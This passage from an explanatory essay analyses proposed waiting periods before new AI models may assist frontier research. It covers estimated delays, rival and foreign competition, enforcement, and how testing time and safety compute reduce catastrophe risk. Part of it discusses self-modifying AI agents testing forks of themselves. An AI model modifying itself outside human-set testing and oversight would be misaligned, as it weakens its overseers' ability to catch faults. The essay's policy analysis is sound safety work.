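With many small steps, the total delay comes close to Gould and Bostock's 126 days for a 60-day wait, but falls further short of their 37 days for a 14-day wait. The match is only rough because the calculation leaves out most of their model. But the calculation does explain why the delay depends so heavily on whether researchers can keep working. With six new models, 360 days of testing delay the company by 105 days.

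In Gould and Bostock's results, the longer wait is 4.3 times as long as the shorter one but causes only 3.4 times the delay. A likely reason is that waiting also slows the arrival of new models. The model under test is then not as far ahead of the one in use, so researchers lose less by not having it.

### What the estimate assumes

The most important assumption is that the previous model is nearly as good as the new one. This is reasonable when models improve in small steps, but Sottiaux's account of Astra suggests that some steps are large. A company gives up more by waiting when the step is large, so that is when it would be most tempted to break the rule.

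The delay also depends on how many models the wait covers. When Lifland estimated the effect of a 60- to 90-day wait, he generously assumed that it began in January 2027 and applied to every incremental improvement. A law that covered only significantly better models would apply less often. In the simplified calculation, one wait for an eightfold jump causes less than half the delay of twelve waits for small improvements.

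Lifland's median estimates of the delay from this wait are about two months for AI that can match the best human researchers, and three and a half to five months for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. For the 14-day wait, his estimates are two weeks and four weeks, respectively. He warns that his estimates for the longer wait are highly uncertain. His figures fit well with Gould and Bostock's but aren't independent confirmation, because both sets come from models built by the AI Futures Project.

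That group expects AI research to become fully automated in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Others get quite different dates from similar assumptions. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapts the group's model so that AI improves more slowly at judging whether a promising experimental result has real value. This one change moves the date at which AI outperforms top experts from June 2027 to February 2029. By the simplified calculation, a slower takeoff need not change the number of days lost to a wait, since that depends on how much research speeds up, not when. But a four-month delay matters less if the whole process takes years.

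In the models, computing power also grows on a fixed schedule, even during a wait, so the researchers have more chips when the wait ends. If a slower company earned less and bought fewer chips, the delay would be longer than estimated.

Finally, every estimate assumes that companies obey the rule. An auditor can check a fingerprint more easily than whether a researcher asked a forbidden model for advice. Amodei also wants companies to give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that Anthropic has begun working with some. Evaluators with this access might notice if staff were ignoring the wait.

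### A low price or too little time

Whether 126 days is good or bad news depends on the purpose of the wait.

If every new model were tested for two months before it helped build the next, superintelligence would arrive only about four months later than otherwise. The same reasoning applies to a self-modifying agent, because the original can keep working while its forks are tested. By the formula above, if a modification would make the agent 5% faster, the agent loses only about three days of work by testing it for 60 days, plus the computing needed to run the forks. If the modification would double its speed, the agent loses 30 days, but such a large change is also more likely to need a careful test.

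This makes long trials look easier to justify than they did when all 60 days counted as lost. But the reduction applies only to lost work. If the first agent to adopt a modification wins a contract or market outright, a rival can still win it during the trial, which is the danger the stopping rule describes.

Four months is not much if the purpose is to gain time for safety research. In his first essay on the subject, Amodei argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not provide that much time. They estimate that the 60-day wait would provide about a third of a year, and the 14-day wait about a tenth.

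Lifland thinks even two years would be far too little, because making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. He supports waiting periods but wants longer ones, and he sees some value in Anthropic's experiment as practice. Häggström is much harsher. He had compared Amodei's first essay to a proposal to slow a car from 90 to 50 kilometres per hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and he now thinks 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50. He optimistically supposes that six more generations of Claude models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the dangerous level. Six 14-day waits would then delay that level by only 84 days, even if all research stopped during each one.

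The critics' objection to the 14-day wait is strong if the wait is meant to slow the whole field, but weaker if it is meant as a test, because the right length for a test depends on how long the faults take to appear.

### Rivals at home and abroad

A company loses less ground to its rivals when a rule makes them all wait than when it waits alone. A company that waited 60 days for every model while its rivals did not could end up about four months behind where it would have been. By Amodei's account of the race, that could be its entire lead. If all the companies waited, their order might hardly change. This may be why Anthropic promises only 14 days on its own, while Amodei asks for a law requiring at least 60.

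OpenAI's Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, made a similar argument, writing that common safety standards would keep more cautious companies from falling behind, according to 凤凰网. They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, with safeguards required before each step up, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They did not say how anyone would enforce this. In September Altman had told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, but Siddiqui notes that reaching an agreement could be difficult. OpenAI still favours competition. *People must remain in control of the future*, the statement Altman and Brockman published on 30 November, credits competition with driving progress and preventing a concentration of power.

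Amodei thinks a company can influence its rivals even without a law. When Anthropic hires people who chose it for some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down about that reason. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few such messages. This could plausibly spread practices that burden companies little, and a 14-day wait might be one of them. He admits that commercial pressure in the other direction is very real, and that a company which leads in order to influence others also speeds up the field.

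Anthropic's 14-day wait covers only its own research, so if the company sold a new model during that time, an outside AI researcher might be able to use it before Anthropic's own researchers could. The law that Amodei proposes would prevent this by forbidding anyone from using the model to improve future frontier models.

A common rule might be harder on smaller companies. Auditors and safety tests cost about the same whatever a company's revenue, and a company with one good model has less to sell while it waits. But a minimum capability level, which annawang includes, would exempt many small developers, and Amodei's wait restricts research rather than sales. Neither helps a small company that reaches the frontier, which would need cheaper tests or help paying for them.

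Foreign competitors are a more serious problem because an American law would not bind them. If the United States were six months ahead of China, a 126-day delay would use up more than two thirds of the lead. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because he thinks democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping export controls on chips. Lifland, by contrast, would pause AI research as soon as possible because the American lead is much shorter than the years of slower progress he thinks are necessary. The pause would be meant partly to show China that the United States is serious, and he would then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing.

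A 60-day wait is a compromise between these positions. It is short enough that a country with a moderate lead could adopt it alone, but the country could lose that lead if the proposed agency extended the wait several times.

### Using the time

A waiting period prevents harm only if people use it to look for faults and then act on what they find. Anthropic's promise forbids one use of the model for two weeks but does not require any particular test. Amodei's proposed law would add risk assessments, mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and a government power to block dangerous deployments. Without these additions, a developer that found a serious fault on day 59 could carry on the next day.

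A 14-day wait is long enough to rule out a random fault that occurs once per 1,000 agent-days. The required 3,000 clean agent-days take about 215 copies running for 14 days, or 50 copies running for 60 days, and a large developer could easily run either test. A 14-day wait would miss a fault that appears only after 60 days of continuous work at ordinary speed, and a 60-day wait is barely long enough to catch it.

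The wait could also give safety researchers time to improve their methods, if they have enough computing. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing between customers, safety research and capability research. Moving computing to safety from capability research also delays new capabilities, which gives safety researchers more time, but moving it from customers causes no such delay. In the model, moving computing from customers to safety early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is lower. The best rule Gan tested that also slows capability research lowers the chance by at most one more percentage point.

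This result depends on Gan's limits on how much service customers may lose and how long capabilities may be delayed. Under those limits, extra safety work achieves far more than a modest delay does. A company with a 60-day wait should therefore spend heavily on tests from the first day, and a self-modifying agent should have its long-running forks ready to start as soon as a variant exists.
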